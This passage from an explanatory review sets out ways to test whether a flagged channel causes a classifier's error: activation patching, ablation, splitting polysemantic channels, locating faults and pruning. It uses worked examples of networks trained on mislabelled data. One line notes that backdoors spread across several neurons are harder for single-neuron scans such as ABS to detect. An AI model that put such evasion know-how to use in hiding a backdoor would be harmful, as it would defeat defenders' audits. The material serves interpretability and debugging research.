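A more direct test would change the channel inside the network. The tester needs a seed image that the network classifies correctly and a generated version that it gets wrong. After running the network on both and saving the flagged channel's feature map each time, the tester makes two more runs:

1. **Removal.** Run the network on the generated image, but replace the flagged channel's map with the one from the seed image. See whether the error disappears.
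2. **Insertion.** Run the network on the seed image, but replace the channel's map with the one from the generated image. See whether the error appears.

All the layers after the swap recompute their values. Researchers call this operation activation patching. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that it is useful because observing activations can reveal correlations with a concept but cannot establish a causal link. Choi and colleagues report neither swap.

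A made-up example shows how to read the results. The margin is the planted person's score minus the correct person's, so the network makes the planted error when the margin is above zero. The margin on the seed image is −6. The edit raises it through both the flagged channel and all the others, and for simplicity the total increase is the sum of these two contributions.

| Rise through the flagged channel | Rise through other channels | Margin on the generated image | Margin after removal | Margin after insertion | Interpretation |
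|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | +2 | −5 (error disappears) | +1 (error appears) | The channel can cause the error alone |
| 4 | 4 | +2 | −2 (error disappears) | −2 (no error) | The channel is needed, but so are others |
| 7 | 7 | +8 | +1 (error remains) | +1 (error appears) | The channel is enough, but so are others |
| 1 | 7 | +2 | +1 (error remains) | −5 (no error) | The cause is mostly elsewhere |

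Only the first result justifies treating the flagged channel as the main cause. In the second case, correcting that channel would prevent this error, but other channels also contribute to it. In the third, the network can reach the same wrong answer another way, so correcting one channel would achieve little. The fourth result can mean that the flagged channel is only correlated with the real cause, or that the fault depends on so many channels that no single one has much effect. Swapping all five of VGG-skin's high-scoring channels together would help distinguish these possibilities.

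The tester should record the scores as well as the answers. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts using language models, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. In the second row, however, the answer stays correct when the channel is inserted, but the margin rises from −6 to −2, so the channel does contribute.

Another option is to calculate what share of the total effect passes through one component, as *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) does. Calculated from the insertion results, the shares in the four rows are 7/8, 4/8, 7/14 and 1/8, or about 88%, 50%, 50% and 13%. The second and third rows have the same share, although removing the channel stops the error in only one of them, so the tester needs both swaps.

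Real contributions may not add up so neatly, and the swaps have other weaknesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can move correlated variables together or create internal states unlike those that real inputs produce. An example of such a state would be a face with dark skin and a pale-skin channel at five times its normal intensity. Swapping randomly chosen channels from the same layer would show how often an arbitrary swap changes the answer. For the digit classifiers, the tester could also avoid FtGAN's artefacts by swapping between ordinary digits and their swollen versions in Morpho-MNIST.

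Even if both swaps succeed, the fault may have begun in a layer before the flagged channel. The saved map contains everything the channel received from earlier layers, so a channel that only passed on a mistake would give the same result. Repeating the swaps layer by layer could trace the mistake back. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) studies image classifiers in a similar way, using matched pairs of images and separate interventions at each layer.

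### What ablation reveals about single channels

Ablation is simpler than swapping because it needs no second image. The experimenter switches off a channel and measures which answers get worse. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies with contrasting results. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's preference for certain classes did not predict how much the network depended on it, while Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on particular classes depended mostly on a few units. So a channel that visibly changes skin colour isn't necessarily more important than one that adds a grid, even though its effect is easier to describe.

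Melander and colleagues measured a channel's importance more directly, by estimating how much it raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer. They did this for every channel in selected blocks of a ResNet-50, on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a few recurring patterns, to find groups of channels that contributed together. These groups correlated with ImageNet's classes more strongly than single channels did.

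For the class "black widow", switching off the 2% of channels that contributed most to the two best-matching groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the tested classes, removing a class took fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. In a layer of 1,024 channels, 2% is about 20, so a tester who switched off only one of them might see little change and wrongly rule out the whole group.

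Their results also show that a highly active channel can either raise or lower an answer's score. Intensity alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and neither does the unexpectedness score, which ignores the channels' effect on the output. Estimating each flagged channel's contribution to the planted person's score would be a quick way to decide which channels to test by swapping.

The visible change in an image can also mislead, because channels respond to what is missing as well as what is present. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested this by pasting patches into images. A patch chosen to suppress a channel had a significantly different effect from random patches for all 512 channels in the final layer it analysed in VGG-19, and for 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. FtGAN might therefore raise a channel's activation by removing something from the image. In the driving network, for example, a channel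 whose activation rises as the centre line fades may respond to bare road, or the line may normally suppress it.

### Channels with several meanings

A single channel can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated patterns. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. If a channel responded to both pale skin and spectacles, raising it could produce either change, and switching it off would affect the recognition of both.

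Hesse and colleagues split these channels according to their inputs from the previous layer. Suppose that a channel's value before the activation function is 2a + 3b + c, where a comes mainly from clocks, b mainly from cauliflowers, and c from both. They replace it with three channels:

```
clock channel        =  2a + c
cauliflower channel  =  3b + c
residual channel     =  c

original channel     =  clock + cauliflower − residual
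                     =  2a + 3b + c
```

The network's output stays the same, but an experimenter can now change one meaning without the other. On average across the polysemantic channels identified in that layer, the two new channels reached 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own concept, and −9% and −21% on images of the other, so the separation is good but imperfect. The method uses class labels to find the two meanings, so it might miss a division such as pale skin and spectacles, which can both occur in photographs of one person.

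*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. Its method collects the image regions that excite a unit most strongly and groups them by which units in the previous layer were responsible. Each group becomes a subunit, and the subunits add up exactly to the original unit. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, splitting units this way raised the paper's measure of how well a unit's strongest images belong together from 36.2 to about 65, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Most of this evidence comes from transformers. The method so far covers linear layers and 1×1 filters, but the channels Choi and colleagues tested in the faulty networks have larger filters.

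A fault can also extend over several units. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) describes a backdoor as a set of neurons. Scans such as ABS, which stimulate one neuron at a time, are less effective against such a backdoor.

### Faults in a known place

Experimenters can measure how well a method locates faults only if they know where the fault is. Engineers who test the hardware that runs neural networks have this information. In *Automatic Test Pattern Generation and Compaction for Deep Neural Networks*, Moussa, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2023) simulate a stuck channel by fixing its whole output at one value for every image. They use gradients to find an image on which the faulty network's output probabilities differ as much as possible from the healthy network's.

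In one experiment, researchers fixed convolutional channels at a value of 6. Their own images changed the network's answer in 100% of cases, compared with 88% for adversarial images and 66% for random ones. When they instead fixed about 6% of the channels at 0, the rates were 88% for their images and 19% for each of the other two kinds. The method needs a healthy copy of the network, which hardware engineers have but other developers may not.

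FtGAN could not find a stuck channel directly. The channel's intensity never changes, so no image can produce the requested change, and its correlations with other channels are undefined. A fairer trial would alter a healthy network so that one channel adds a large amount to a particular person's score only when the channel's intensity exceeds its highest value on the training data. The network would behave normally on all its training images, and the experimenters would know which channel FtGAN should flag.

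*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) attempts a coarser localisation. It divides a ResNet-18 into an encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and a head, the final layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. A trained map translates the encoder's numbers into those of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For an image that the ResNet gets wrong and CLIP gets right, CLIP then classifies the translated numbers. If CLIP now fails too, the paper attributes the error to the encoder. If CLIP is still correct, the encoder evidently preserved the necessary information, and the paper attributes the error to the head.

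The ResNet misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of these correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of the errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the method, they randomised a few weights in a known place and repeated the analysis:

| Where they damaged the network | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
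| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One late block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method assigned 91% of the errors correctly in the first case and 98% in the second, but only 28% when the damage was confined to one block. Locating a fault in a single channel would be even harder. Hu and colleagues also tested only one network and one dataset, and random damage may be easier to locate than a rule learned from wrong labels.

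Their division still helps in thinking about VGG-skin. Its convolutional channels may detect pale skin quite accurately, while its later layers wrongly treat pale skin as evidence for one person. Both swaps could then flag the pale-skin channel because the information passes through it, even though the mistake lies in how the later layers use it.

### Repairing the network

The practical way to test a diagnosis is to act on it and check whether the defect disappears. Choi and colleagues do not report switching off or correcting any channels they flagged, and DeepFeature's retraining experiments measured only accuracy.

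The simplest repair is pruning, which removes a channel by fixing its output at zero. One of the hardware faults does the same thing, and Moussa and colleagues found that a single stuck channel had only a limited effect on a convolutional network's accuracy. Pruning one channel may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but for the same reason it may not remove the defect. Pruning many channels is riskier, as Melander and colleagues' loss of the "black widow" class shows. Ghorbani and Zou blocked an adversarial attack by removing 16 filters, but this lowered ordinary accuracy by seven percentage points.

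Average accuracy can hide the harm that pruning a channel does to particular groups. A pale-skin channel may also help a face recogniser to identify people who do have pale skin, so pruning it could replace one error with others for the same group. Pruning can also raise or lower accuracy on other classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz in a music classifier improved its accuracy on country and pop.

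AlexNet-SW would make a convenient test case because it gets 99% of normal digits right but only 1% of swollen ones. An experimenter could prune channel 234, which Choi and colleagues linked to swollen strokes, and measure both accuracies again, then do the same separately for each of the other 19 selected channels for comparison. If accuracy on swollen digits rose only when channel 234 was pruned, that would be good evidence that the method had located the fault. If it rose only when several channels were pruned together, the defect would lie in those channels as a group.

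Polysemantic channels need a more precise repair. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits that supported a particular concept, such as a cake, in a photo-captioning model. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of their other content than when the researchers suppressed whole neurons. A similar edit might weaken the link between pale skin and the planted person while preserving the channel's other uses, but nobody has shown this for a network trained on wrong labels.

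For such a network, correcting the labels fixes the source of the fault, and the flagged channel can help find the wrong labels even if it isn't the cause. A developer could sort the training images by the channel's intensity and check the labels of those at the top. In the green-hair case, these photographs would show different people under the same name. After correcting the names and retraining, the developer would have to test the new network on both green-haired and ordinary faces.
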